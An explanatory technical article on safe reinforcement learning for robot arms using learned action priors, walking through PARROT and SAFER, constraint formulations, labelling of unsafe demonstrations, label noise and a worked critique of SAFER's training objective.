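# Safe robot reinforcement learning with learned action priors

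## What a learned action prior is

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards and gradually favoring the actions that earn more. A learned action prior is a statistical model that engineers fit to recorded experience from earlier tasks before the robot starts a new one. For each situation, the model gives a probability distribution over the actions that made sense there, and the robot learns the new task by choosing among those actions rather than all the actions its motors can produce. Researchers first built these priors to save training time. They later used them for safety, which also requires assuming that the recorded experience contains information about which actions do damage.

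For *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) built 40 simulated tasks, modeled on the game Operation, in which a robot arm must lift an object out of a box without touching the sides. A fixed camera supplies a 48 by 48 pixel image. The arm earns a reward of 1 when the object comes out and −1 at every step until then, and any step at which it touches the box is a safety violation. An untrained network sends the motors more or less random commands, which rarely produce a grasp and, in a narrow box, often drive the arm into the wall. Because the reward stays the same until the object comes out, a near miss earns no more than a wild swing, and the arm keeps moving more or less at random. When Slack and colleagues trained a network from scratch for 50,000 steps on each of six test tasks, the arm averaged between 756 and 2,736 violations per task. Its success rate stayed at zero on five tasks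 and reached 2.3% on the sixth. These contacts do no damage in a simulator, but on a real bench each one could crack the box or bend the gripper.

### States, actions and violations

Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in a state s (in the box tasks, the camera image) and takes an action a (a motor command). The environment gives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick an action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind many of the results below, trains one network to estimate the return of each action and another to pick actions, balancing high estimated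 return against randomness.

Safety appears nowhere in this description. Slack and colleagues add it through a violation function ω(s, a), which equals 1 if taking action a in state s is a safety violation and 0 if not. Their requirement applies at each step: in every state s, the policy μ must satisfy

W(s) = E[ω(s, a) | μ, s] ≤ ε.

Because ω is either 0 or 1, the expectation on the left is the probability of a violation at that step. The largest probability allowed is ε.

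A constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of safe reinforcement learning, sets a budget for the whole episode instead. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, training maximises expected total reward subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ,

where c is a cost between 0 and 1, γ discounts later costs and ξ is the budget. With c = ω and no discounting, the left side is the expected number of violations.

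These requirements allow different behavior. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the budget allows an average of five violations per episode. An arm meets this budget if it brushes the box for five steps in every episode, or if it avoids contact in nine episodes out of ten and grinds against the wall for fifty steps in the tenth. A per-step limit can still allow a high chance of contact over many steps. If the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one touch in fifty steps is about 40%.

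For many robots, the natural safety requirement applies to the whole episode, for instance a probability of at least 99% that no collision occurs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of requirement and shows that it is not equivalent to a cumulative budget. The chance of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use, so a budget of 0.01 expected violations per episode guarantees the 99% requirement. But this budget is stricter than necessary. It rejects a policy that makes one long contact in every hundred episodes, because a long contact counts as several violations, even though that policy meets the 99% requirement.

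When the limit holds matters as much as what form it takes. Mestres and colleagues point out that standard algorithms give no safety guarantee during training or after deployment, and for a robot that learns on real hardware, training is the more dangerous period. Slack and colleagues make the problem harder by assuming that ω is unavailable in the new task. The reward in that task depends only on whether the object came out, not how, so all safety information has to come from earlier data.

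### A generative model as an action space

A generative model is a network that produces samples resembling its training data. An image model takes random numbers and returns a picture. A generative model of robot behaviour takes a vector of random numbers z together with the state s and returns a motor command:

a = f(z; s).

If z is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the function f outputs commands in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the data for that state. This distribution over commands is the action prior, and f is the decoder. Some decoders output a short sequence of commands, usually called a skill, for each z.

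To use the model for learning, engineers freeze the decoder and replace the random draw of z with a new, much smaller network, the task policy π(z | s). At each step, the task policy reads the state s and outputs an abstract action z, the decoder turns z into a motor command, and the robot executes it. The learning algorithm then uses the reward to update the task policy.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this as a second decision process with the same states. Its actions are the vectors z, its transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, f(z; s)) and its reward is r(s, f(z; s)). Because the decoder is now part of the environment, almost any reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions works without modification and needs only the decoder's outputs, not its weights. *OGPO* (2026) describes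 the method in the same terms.

A learned action prior helps from the start of training. When an untrained task policy outputs standard Gaussian vectors, the decoder turns them into reaches and grasps like those in the data, so the robot explores plausible movements instead of flailing.

### Three decoders

A normalizing flow is a decoder with an inverse. Each z gives exactly one command and each command comes from exactly one z, so the model can run backwards, from a recorded command to the abstract action that would have produced it. Invertibility also gives the exact probability density of any command, through the change-of-variables formula:

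p(a | s) = p_Z(f⁻¹(a; s)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a; s)/∂a|.

The first factor is the Gaussian density at the z that corresponds to a. The second corrects for how the decoder stretches or squeezes space.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let a be the sideways speed of the gripper in centimetres per second, positive to the right, and suppose the gripper is close to the right wall of the box. In that state, a simple flow might be f(z) = −2 + 0.5z, which mostly moves the gripper left. Its inverse is z = 2(a + 2), whose derivative is 2, so p(a) is twice the Gaussian density at 2(a + 2). The factor of 2 arises because the decoder maps each unit of z to half a unit of speed, which concentrates the same probability in half the range. For a = −2, z is 0 and the density is 2 × 0.399 = 0.80. For a = −1, z is 2 and the density falls to 0.11. A move towards the wall, a = +1, requires z = 6, and its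 density is about 0.00000001. In the middle of the box, the same network might output f(z) = 2z, so the same command, a = +1, would correspond to z = 0.5 and have a density of 0.18.

A straight-line map like this one can only produce a bell curve. Practical flows stack several nonlinear layers that each depend on the state, and can produce separate peaks for passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Training adjusts the layers to make the recorded commands as probable as possible under the formula.

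A conditional variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps a recorded command and its state to a distribution over z, and a decoder, which maps z and the state back to a command. Training penalises poor reconstruction and encodings that stray far from a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian. The model has no inverse. Some commands may correspond to no z, and the density of a command can only be approximated. The decoder's limited range can help in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without new trials and its value estimates are unreliable for actions the data do not cover. *PLAS* (2020) uses a decoder that reproduces only the kinds of action in the dataset, which keeps the policy where the estimates are reliable. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains such a decoder to favour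 safe actions and then optimises reward within its latent space.

Diffusion policies, the third kind of decoder, start with a vector of pure noise and remove the noise step by step until a motor command remains. Flow-matching policies work similarly. If the denoising steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines the command, so it can serve as the abstract action. Wagenmaker and colleagues used this approach on real robots, and in some cases success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. They chose diffusion because it has worked far better than normalizing flows in practical robotics, accepting the loss of any guarantee that every command remains reachable.

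Different noise vectors may also lead to nearly the same command. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) explains that the method uses this by first learning the value of commands and then transferring those values to noise vectors the robot has never tried. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that the method fails when applied directly to the larger action spaces of vision-language-action models, which are generalist networks that map images and instructions to movement.

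A diffusion decoder's outputs match the recorded behaviour only when the input noise is Gaussian. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the match may fail once a task policy selects the noise. The decoder's actions may then be unsafe even if the demonstrations were safe.

All of these decoders ordinarily learn from recordings that include the motor commands. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) instead learns the latent actions mostly from recordings without commands, and uses a small set of recordings with commands to connect those actions to the robot's motors.

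### From reduced action sets to safety priors

Researchers were transferring actions between tasks before any of these networks existed. In *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*, Sherstov and Stone (2005) had a program learn one task with the full set of actions, keep those that its near-optimal solution used, and offer only those in later tasks. In their grid world, an action was a direction plus a speed, and the fastest 62% of the actions were never worth taking, so dropping them could speed up learning considerably without making the solution worse. But the reduced set was the same in every state, and it was biased toward the first task. When the first goal was in the southeast corner, the solution used only south and east moves. With only those moves, a second goal in the northwest was practically unreachable from most cells. To reduce this bias, Sherstov and Stone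 gave randomly chosen states arbitrary values, solved this distorted task as well, and pooled the actions from both solutions.

Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Action priors for learning domain invariances*, defined the prior as a separate distribution over actions for each state. They learned it from the value functions of solved tasks and used it to bias exploration. The simplest version counts how many solved tasks favoured each action in a given state. In front of an obstacle, some solutions go left and others right, so both actions get weight and driving straight ahead gets almost none. Averaging the solutions instead of counting them would send the robot into the obstacle. A small constant added to every count keeps untried actions possible. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) applied the same approach to robots, using previously solved tasks instead of expensive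 expert demonstrations.

These priors record actions that worked. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues instead built a prior from actions that failed. They measured how much worse each action in a state was than the best action there, in each of several solved tasks. They gave an artificial penalty to actions that were both very bad and bad in all the tasks, such as driving into a wall, and the program learned the prior from these penalties. When a robot exploring a new task proposed an action that the prior rated below average, the program blocked it with a probability of 0.95 and substituted a better-rated one.

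Karimpanal and colleagues also calculated how much this reduces unsafe exploration. With four actions, one of them unsafe, an agent with a perfect prior would make 5% as many unsafe exploratory moves as an agent exploring purely at random, and an agent whose prior has a correctness of 0.9 would make about 18% as many. In their simulations, the prior reduced collisions and sped up learning. A constrained method with direct access to the violation function was much safer still but learned the task poorly.

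In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a prior to replace the action space rather than to nudge exploration. A randomised script drove a simulated arm among more than 50 everyday objects, and they kept the 50,000 recordings, each 25 steps long, that ended in a successful grasp or rearrangement. They trained a four-layer normalizing flow on these recordings, without reward labels, and conditioned each layer on the camera image. For a new task with unfamiliar objects, PARROT starts the task policy as the flow's base distribution, a standard Gaussian, and trains it with soft actor-critic.

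PARROT solved all the tasks, while soft actor-critic alone made no progress on any of them and a policy that began by imitating the whole dataset made progress on only two. Replacing the flow with a conditional variational autoencoder gave a similar start, but learning levelled off sooner, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder's lack of an inverse. Using the flow only as a source of exploratory actions, with the task policy still issuing raw motor commands, made learning slower and less stable. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the ranking of close competitors is uncertain, but PARROT's advantage over learning from scratch is clear.

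PARROT was designed to speed up learning, and Singh and colleagues left safe exploration to future work. Slack and colleagues argued that even a model trained only on successful, careful behaviour can produce unsafe actions. Such actions are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and deep generative models are known to handle such inputs badly, sometimes assigning them a higher likelihood than the training data. When Slack and colleagues checked PARROT on held-out grasping data, it gave high likelihood to unsafe actions.

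A prior built from successes often improves safety as a by-product, but not reliably. PARROT was clearly safer than learning from scratch on three of the six box tasks, and on two others the difference was within the spread between runs. On the remaining task, PARROT averaged 6,332 violations, compared with 2,045 for learning from scratch.

SAFER keeps PARROT's flow but trains it on unsafe examples as well as safe ones, with an objective that lowers the likelihood of the unsafe ones. It also gives the decoder a safety context c, a vector inferred from the last few images, so that a = f(z; s, c). The decoder needs this context because an object the arm must avoid may be hidden in the current image but visible in an earlier one.

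### Likely actions and possible actions

A prior can make good actions more likely or rule bad actions out, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. PARROT only makes good actions more likely. Its flow is invertible, so every motor command can be produced by some z, including the commands that hit the wall. Singh and colleagues wanted this because a robot that can reach every action can still discover behaviour that is not in the data.

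In the one-dimensional flow above, moving right near the right wall required z = 6. A standard Gaussian produces a value that extreme, in either direction, about twice in a billion draws, so an untrained task policy will almost never make that move. The prior delays the violation but does not prevent it, because training moves the task policy away from the Gaussian and towards whatever earns reward. In the box tasks, every step loses a point and touching the wall has no penalty. If dragging the object up along the wall gets it out sooner, z = 6 earns more reward, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such actions.

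Karimpanal and colleagues block a bad action 95% of the time rather than always, because the standard proof that learning converges requires every action to keep some chance of being tried. Sherstov and Stone remove actions entirely, and their northwest goal shows the harm in removing the wrong ones. SAFER also rules out actions. It makes unsafe actions less likely and then applies a limit η to the components of z, which would exclude z = 6 in the example.

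In practice, a prior that formally forbids nothing can still make a task unlearnable. When Singh and colleagues trained their flow on grasping alone and then applied it to pick-and-place tasks, success stayed close to zero. Those tasks require the gripper to open while holding something, which never happened in the training data. Some z still mapped to that command, but the task policy did not find it. Which actions the prior effectively rules out depends on gaps in the data, whether the missing actions are dangerous or merely rare. Excluding dangerous actions on purpose requires labeled examples of them, which for the box tasks means recordings of the arm hitting the box.

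## Collecting and labelling safe and unsafe demonstrations

Slack and colleagues built the box tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator. For each of the 40 tasks, they picked a random object from the simulator's library and generated a container of random height and width to fit it. The robot is an arm with five degrees of freedom and a gripper. They collected recordings from these tasks to train the prior, and used six of the more complex tasks for evaluation.

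A script from the PARROT experiments, not a human operator, controlled the arm and moved the gripper towards the object. Slack and colleagues added random noise to the script's commands to make the recordings more varied. This crude setup suits the purpose because a noisy arm heading straight for an object in a narrow box will sometimes hit the sides. The size of the dataset is uncertain. The paper gives "a total of 1,000,000 steps" in a sentence about what the script did for each task, which could mean a million steps per task (40 million altogether) or a million across all 40 tasks (about 25,000 each). The smaller total is close to the 1.25 million steps in PARROT's own dataset.

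Each step has two labels. The violation label ω marks contact with the box, and the second label records whether the step belongs to an attempt that got the object out. A successful attempt can include unsafe steps, for example when the arm drags the object up along the wall. An arm that only hovers above the box produces safe steps but doesn't get the object out. SAFER needs safe steps from successful attempts as examples to imitate, and unsafe steps as examples to avoid. Slack and colleagues also stored the preceding camera images with each step, for the safety context.

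Researchers label recordings as safe or unsafe instead of writing a safety rule for each new task, because success is usually much easier to define than safety. For example, it is easy to check whether a robot has cut an apple in half, but there are too many dangerous ways to use a knife to list.

### Why safe recordings alone can mislead

A simple way to build a safe prior is to delete every unsafe step and train on the rest. Training then maximises the average of log p(a | s) over the remaining state-action pairs. The density in each state integrates to 1, so raising it at the recorded commands lowers it at others in the same state. But in states that the recordings do not cover, training does not directly lower the density of unsafe commands, which depends on how the network generalises.

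In the one-dimensional flow from the previous section, moving right was a plausible command in the middle of the box and had almost no probability near the right wall. If no safe recording shows the gripper that close to the wall, the network may keep using the mapping it learned for the middle, so moving right stays just as likely even though it now hits the wall. Deleting the unsafe steps makes such gaps in the data more likely, because many of the images with the gripper close to a wall come from steps at which it touched the wall.

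Such gaps could explain why PARROT rated unsafe actions as likely in the held-out test, since Slack and colleagues had trained it only on safe steps from successful attempts. They measured how many state-action pairs in high-likelihood regions were unsafe, and ran the same test on SAFER, which gave unsafe pairs much lower likelihood. Although the test measured only likelihoods, PARROT's behaviour on the new tasks was consistent with the result. Its violations spiked early in training, when the task policy still relies mostly on the actions the prior makes likely.

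Slack and colleagues found that PARROT succeeded less often and committed more violations per step when they trained it on the unsafe steps from successful attempts as well as the safe ones. PARROT is trained by maximum likelihood, which treats every recorded action as something to imitate. If 20% of the commands recorded in some state hit the wall, the best-fitting model gives those commands 20% of the probability. PARROT's objective has no term that lowers the likelihood of unsafe actions, so training on unsafe examples can only make it more likely to repeat them.

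Another of their comparisons nearly isolates the value of negative examples. They gave PARROT the same kind of safety context as SAFER but trained it only on safe, successful data. This version averaged 1,039 to 5,929 violations per task, while SAFER averaged 7 to 1,707 and had fewer on every task. It also had more violations than plain PARROT on five of the six tasks, so the context alone did not make the arm safer. However, SAFER also benefits from the limit on abstract actions, so negative examples may not explain the whole gap.

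Filtering is still far better than imitating everything. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained imitation policies on simulated driving and locomotion tasks with a cost budget for each episode. Across 15 pooled tasks, the upper confidence limit on the chance of an episode exceeding its budget was 63% for policies that copied all the recordings and 24% for policies that copied only those within budget. Yet even with perfect labels and no unsafe recordings in the training set, the average cost exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks. On one of them, it was 36.8 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to copying errors and recordings that were only just within budget. They tested ordinary policies, not priors, so the results apply to PARROT only by analogy.

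### Where the unsafe examples come from

A simulator can easily produce violations, and its software can detect every contact. On real hardware, someone has to cause damage or find records of past failures. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that SAFER may learn little about safety where no such records exist and nobody can simulate the failure. Some fields routinely collect failures. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, give the example of drivers running red lights. Their method needs only a small set of bad trajectories, 50 in their experiments, alongside a larger, unlabelled collection.

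The unsafe demonstrations still have to perform the task well. Burnwal and colleagues normally chose trajectories with high reward and high cost. When they used demonstrations that were both unsafe and unsuccessful, none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy. There are many ways to fail at a task, and a few dozen demonstrations cannot cover them all. For the box tasks, this suggests that recording a good grasp that scrapes the side is more useful than recording an arm flailing against the box.

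Labelling a million steps by hand, at one second each, would take one person 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. A supervisor can more easily watch a recording and stop it at the first violation, but this gives only one label per trajectory and does not show which earlier actions led to the violation. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread that single label over the steps before it. They train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether a trajectory will end in a violation, and set each step's cost to the rise in that prediction. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the rises are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is added to the last step so that the costs sum to the original label of 1. In simulated driving and reaching tasks, this method cut violations roughly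 fivefold. Gelo and colleagues point out that the costs reflect correlation, so a high cost marks a risky situation but not necessarily the action that caused it.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) also learns from coarse labels, and tests this with a human annotator. For each training run, the annotator watched 100 recordings of a simulated running robot and marked those in which it fell. The resulting policies stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because there were only ten test runs for each of three training runs, but the experiment shows that a modest amount of human labelling can be enough to learn from.

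Annotators can easily spot a fall, but they need training for harder judgements. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a study of safety labels for driving, found that untrained annotators gave noisier labels, especially in ambiguous cases that called for a strict worst-case judgement. It recommends showing annotators calibrated examples before they start labelling.

Near-misses are one source of ambiguity. SAFER labels only contact as unsafe, so if the arm swings towards the wall at step 10 and touches it at step 11, step 10 counts as safe even though it made the contact almost inevitable. One remedy is to widen the definition of unsafe. In their driving task, Gelo and colleagues include any approach within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, mark a decision as unsafe if a violation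 follows within the length of one skill. They treat all other decisions as unlabelled rather than safe, because a decision that did no harm in the recording may still have come close. If the data has a numerical cost for every step, as in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it can also show how dangerous each step was.

A single definition of unsafe behaviour may not fit every task. In an example adapted from Slack and colleagues, a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a pot of boiling water. If the recordings include both and the model cannot tell which object the gripper holds, opening the gripper appears as both an action to imitate and one to avoid in what looks like the same state. Similarly, Low and colleagues note that leaving the lane may be acceptable when a car is avoiding a pothole at low speed, but not when it is travelling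 at high speed on a clear road. SAFER's safety context is meant to carry this information, but the experiments hardly test it because all 40 tasks share the rule that the arm must not touch the box.

### How wrong labels contaminate the safe set

Suppose a labeller misses 5% of the unsafe actions and makes no other mistakes. If 200,000 of a million recorded steps are unsafe, the labeller puts 10,000 of them in the safe set with the 800,000 safe steps. About 1.2% of the safe set is then unsafe.

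But the average hides the states that matter most. Take 10,000 steps recorded with the gripper close to a wall, and suppose that it touches the wall in 9,000 of them. The same 5% error rate puts 450 of these contacts into the safe set, next to only 1,000 careful moves. In these states, 31% of the "safe" examples are unsafe, and a model that fits them well will hit the wall almost a third of the time. In general, if a share u of the actions in a state is unsafe and the labeller misses a share e of those, the contaminated share of the safe set is

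e·u / (1 − u + e·u).

This is small when unsafe actions are rare and grows quickly as they come to dominate. SAFER is partly protected because the other 8,550 contacts remain in the unsafe set and lower the likelihood of such moves. Slack and colleagues list poor labels among SAFER's limitations but do not measure their effect.

Recent experiments have tested the effect of labelling errors. Burnwal and colleagues replaced up to half of their bad examples with ordinary trajectories in one navigation task. Results worsened as the share grew, although at 20% their method still outperformed the alternatives. Gelo and colleagues shifted the stop label by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, flipped the labels of 20% of trajectories. Violations rose less with their method than with a classifier or the raw stop labels, probably because spreading the cost over many steps reduces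 the effect of timing errors.

Low and colleagues tested a method that, unlike offline methods, collects new data from the simulator as it learns. They trained on 1,000 labelled trajectories and counted an average cost above 25 as a violation of the constraint. For a simulated four-legged robot, the cost barely changed, from 16.3 with clean labels to 17.2 with 20% of them wrong. For a one-legged hopper, it rose from 18.0 with clean labels to 33.9 with only 5% wrong and 49.0 with 20% wrong. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55 in that last case. Low and colleagues call their method robust to moderate noise, which is fair for most of the tasks they tested but generous for the hopper.

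Haroon and Fleming instead limit the fraction of unsafe trajectories in the selected data. A network learns to score trajectories from comparisons of short clips, in which the labeller says only which clip is safer. The procedure keeps the trajectories that score above a threshold and checks this selection using 200 randomly drawn trajectories that the labeller has judged individually. If few enough of the judged trajectories above the threshold are unsafe, the procedure certifies that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. Otherwise, it issues no certificate. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%.

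Flipping up to 30% of the comparisons never produced a false certificate, because the guarantee depends only on the 200 individual judgements, which were not corrupted. However, the procedure issued certificates on only 6 of 20 tasks, and it could not certify a 5% ceiling on unsafe trajectories for any task. The strictest threshold keeps the top 15% of trajectories, so only about 30 of the 200 judged ones fall above it. If 5% of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would still contain no unsafe trajectories about 21% of the time, so even a sample with none is not enough to certify the 5% ceiling.

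### Deliberately poisoned recordings

Deliberate tampering can do more harm than random mistakes. Developers share robot datasets because they are expensive, which gives malicious contributors an opportunity. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a small part of a shared dataset to minimise the trained policy's reward, and who needs no knowledge of robotics. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes such attacks harder to detect by replacing fixed local limits on the changes with one overall limit. Defences are less developed. According to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work with formal guarantees dealt mainly with altered rewards, and results for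 more general poisoning were mostly theoretical.

An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing a small number of safety labels. In the example above, only 450 of a million steps (0.045%) were wrongly labelled, but 31% of the steps labelled safe near the wall were actually unsafe. A random check of 200 steps would have about a 9% chance of including any of the wrong labels. Checking the steps labelled safe near the wall would reveal the problem almost immediately, but developers would have to suspect already that they should look there.

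## Training a prior that depends on state and context

SAFER trains two networks, a decoder and an encoder, together on the labelled recordings. The decoder is a normalizing flow with parameters φ that computes the exact density p_φ(a | s, c) of any motor command a in state s and safety context c. The encoder, with parameters ρ, reads a window of recent images, Λ, and outputs a probability distribution q_ρ(c | Λ) over the context. The recordings have labels for commands but not for contexts, so training must find values of c that help the decoder separate safe commands from unsafe ones. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) describes the combination as a variational autoencoder with a flow for its decoder.

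The flow is a Real NVP, which takes little compute to run in either direction. Each layer splits its input in two. It passes one part through unchanged and also feeds that part, along with s and c, to a small network that outputs a scale and a shift for the other part. Inverting the layer means subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale. The determinant in the change-of-variables formula is a product of the scales. SAFER stacks three such layers.

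### The bound for safe actions

Maximum likelihood would choose the parameters that make the recorded safe commands most probable. But the decoder's density depends on c, which nobody observed, so the density of a command in a state is an average over contexts:

p(a | s) = ∫ p_φ(a | s, c) p(c) dc.

Here p(c) is a distribution chosen in advance, usually a standard Gaussian. The integral is too expensive to compute exactly, and most values of c contribute almost nothing to it. The encoder narrows the search to contexts that fit the images. Multiplying and dividing by q_ρ(c | Λ) turns the integral into an average over the encoder's distribution, and because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. So

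log p(a | s) ≥ E_q[log p_φ(a | s, c)] − KL(q_ρ(c | Λ) ‖ p(c)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is the average log-density of the safe command over contexts drawn from the encoder. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the encoder returns p(c) regardless of the images and grows as the encoder's output becomes more specific.

Suppose the context has only two values, wall on the right and wall on the left, each with probability 0.5. A leftward command has a density of 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so its average density is 0.45, with a log of −0.80. An encoder that always returns 50:50 has zero divergence, but the average log-density is only −1.26. If the images let the encoder put 90% on the right-hand wall, the average log-density rises by 0.83 to −0.43, while the divergence rises to 0.37. Subtracting the divergence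 from the average log-density gives a bound of −0.80, which almost exactly matches the log of the average density.

SAFER's encoder receives only images, without the command that an ordinary variational autoencoder would encode, because at run time the robot has to infer c before it picks a command.

### The constraint on unsafe actions

So far the objective only raises the density of safe commands, as PARROT's does. Slack and colleagues add a chance constraint, which requires a bad event to be unlikely rather than impossible. The bad event is that the density of a recorded unsafe command, a_u, exceeds a threshold δ. It is a matter of chance because the density depends on c, which is random. If α is the largest chance allowed, the problem is to maximise

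E_q[log p_φ(a | s, c)] − KL(q_ρ(c | Λ) ‖ p(c)) − λ′α, subject to P(p_φ(a_u | s, c) > δ) ≤ α.

The weight λ′ penalizes a large α, so the best α is the smallest value that satisfies the constraint, which is the probability that α bounds. Substituting that probability for α removes the constraint and leaves a penalty of λ′ · P(p_φ(a_u | s, c) > δ).

This penalty is hard to optimise, because for any given c it changes only when the density crosses δ. Markov's inequality gives a smooth replacement. For any quantity X that is never negative, P(X > δ) ≤ E[X]/δ. (If X exceeds δ a fifth of the time, its average must be at least δ/5.) Densities are never negative, so the penalty is at most (λ′/δ) · E[p_φ(a_u | s, c)]. Writing λ for λ′/δ gives a lower bound on the original objective:

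E_q[log p_φ(a | s, c) − λ p_φ(a_u | s, c)] − KL(q_ρ(c | Λ) ‖ p(c)).

The bound can be loose. Suppose the unsafe command has a density of 0.02 in nine contexts out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth. The chance that its density exceeds δ = 0.1 is then 10%, but the bound from Markov's inequality is 68%.

In the last step, Slack and colleagues replace the unsafe density with its logarithm, for numerical stability. This gives the objective that SAFER maximises:

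E_q[log p_φ(a | s, c) − λ log p_φ(a_u | s, c)] − KL(q_ρ(c | Λ) ‖ p(c)).

The formula uses a safe and an unsafe command from the same state, but few recordings include both for the same image. The training algorithm instead draws one batch from the safe set and another from the unsafe set, and subtracts a KL term for each. The published pseudocode infers the context for the unsafe batch from the safe batch's images. This is probably a misprint, since that context would contain no information about the scene where the violation happened.

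### One update with numbers

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gripper is now near the right wall, but the flow still uses the mapping for the middle of the box, f(z) = 2z. Its density is a bell curve with centre m = 0 and width 2. In this state, a safe recording contains the command −2 and an unsafe one contains +1. Their densities are 0.121 and 0.176, so the prior gives the higher density to the command that hits the wall.

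In this example, training adjusts only the centre, m. The slope of log p(a) with respect to m is (a − m)/4, which is −0.5 for the safe command and 0.25 for the unsafe one. With λ = 0.5, the slope of the whole objective is −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.625, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves the centre to −0.625. The safe command's density rises to 0.157 and the unsafe command's falls to 0.143, which reverses their order. With the safe example alone, the centre would move to −0.5 and both densities would be 0.151.

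The context c is constant here. In the real model, the same update also changes the encoder, because the decoder depends on c. To make this possible, the algorithm uses the reparameterization trick, drawing c as a mean plus a standard deviation times random noise so that gradients can pass through the mean and the standard deviation.

### Where the derivation fails

Markov's inequality replaces the penalty with a larger one, which keeps the lower bound valid. The switch to the logarithm then makes the penalty smaller. For every positive p, log p is at most p − 1, so −λ log p is at least λ − λp. The final objective is therefore at least λ higher than the bound it replaces. It can also be higher than the original objective, so it isn't the lower bound that Slack and colleagues say it is.

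The flow adapted to the wall, f(z) = −2 + 0.5z, gives a counterexample. Under this flow, the command +1 has a density of about 0.00000001, far below any sensible threshold, so the original penalty is zero. The log of that density is −18.2, so the final objective adds a bonus of 18.2λ. This bonus grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

The two versions also produce very different gradients. For this flow, the slope of log p(+1) with respect to the centre is 12, while the slope of p(+1) is about 0.00000015. The penalty in the derivation, which uses p, loses its effect once an unsafe command is very unlikely. The penalty in the final objective, which uses log p, has a stronger effect the further the command is from the centre of the bell curve, so the largest gradients come from violations that the prior already makes very unlikely.

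Repeating the update can lower the safe command's density. In the earlier example, the flow starts with centre 0 and width 2. With the width fixed and λ = 0.5, the centre passes the safe command at −2 and settles at −5. The safe command's density is then 0.065, about half its value before training. If training can also narrow the flow, reducing the width from 2 to 1 raises the objective from 0.32 to 4.04 but cuts the safe command's density further, to 0.004. The objective improves because the unsafe command loses density even faster. With λ = 1 or more, the centre never settles.

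Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe term is unbounded and can become numerically unstable when the density is very small. They clip the gradients, scaling down any that exceed a set size, and freeze the unsafe term if it starts to diverge. Clipping only slows the divergence, because the objective still has no maximum. Freezing the term stops the divergence, but then training no longer uses it to lower the probability of unsafe commands that are still likely.

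The logarithm does have two advantages. First, a density's value depends on its units, so 0.18 per centimetre per second is the same as 18 per metre per second. Switching from centimetres to metres would multiply the effect of the penalty λp by a hundred, but it only adds a constant to log p and doesn't change the gradient. Second, the density of a command with many components can be too large or too small for a computer to represent, and working with the logarithm avoids this.

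The chance constraint was only loosely tied to safety in the first place. It limits the density at recorded unsafe commands, whereas the per-step requirement W(s) ≤ ε limits the total probability of all commands that cause a violation. A low density spread over a wide range of dangerous commands can still add up to a high probability.

### How much the unsafe examples contribute

Slack and colleagues tried λ values of 0.0001 and 0.00001, far smaller than the one in the example. With λ = 0.0001, the centre settles at −2.0003, so it hardly overshoots. But the unsafe example also has little effect, moving the centre by 0.000025 in the first update, compared with 0.5 for the safe example. In the original problem, if δ were 0.1, breaking the chance constraint with certainty would lower the prior's objective by only 0.00001.

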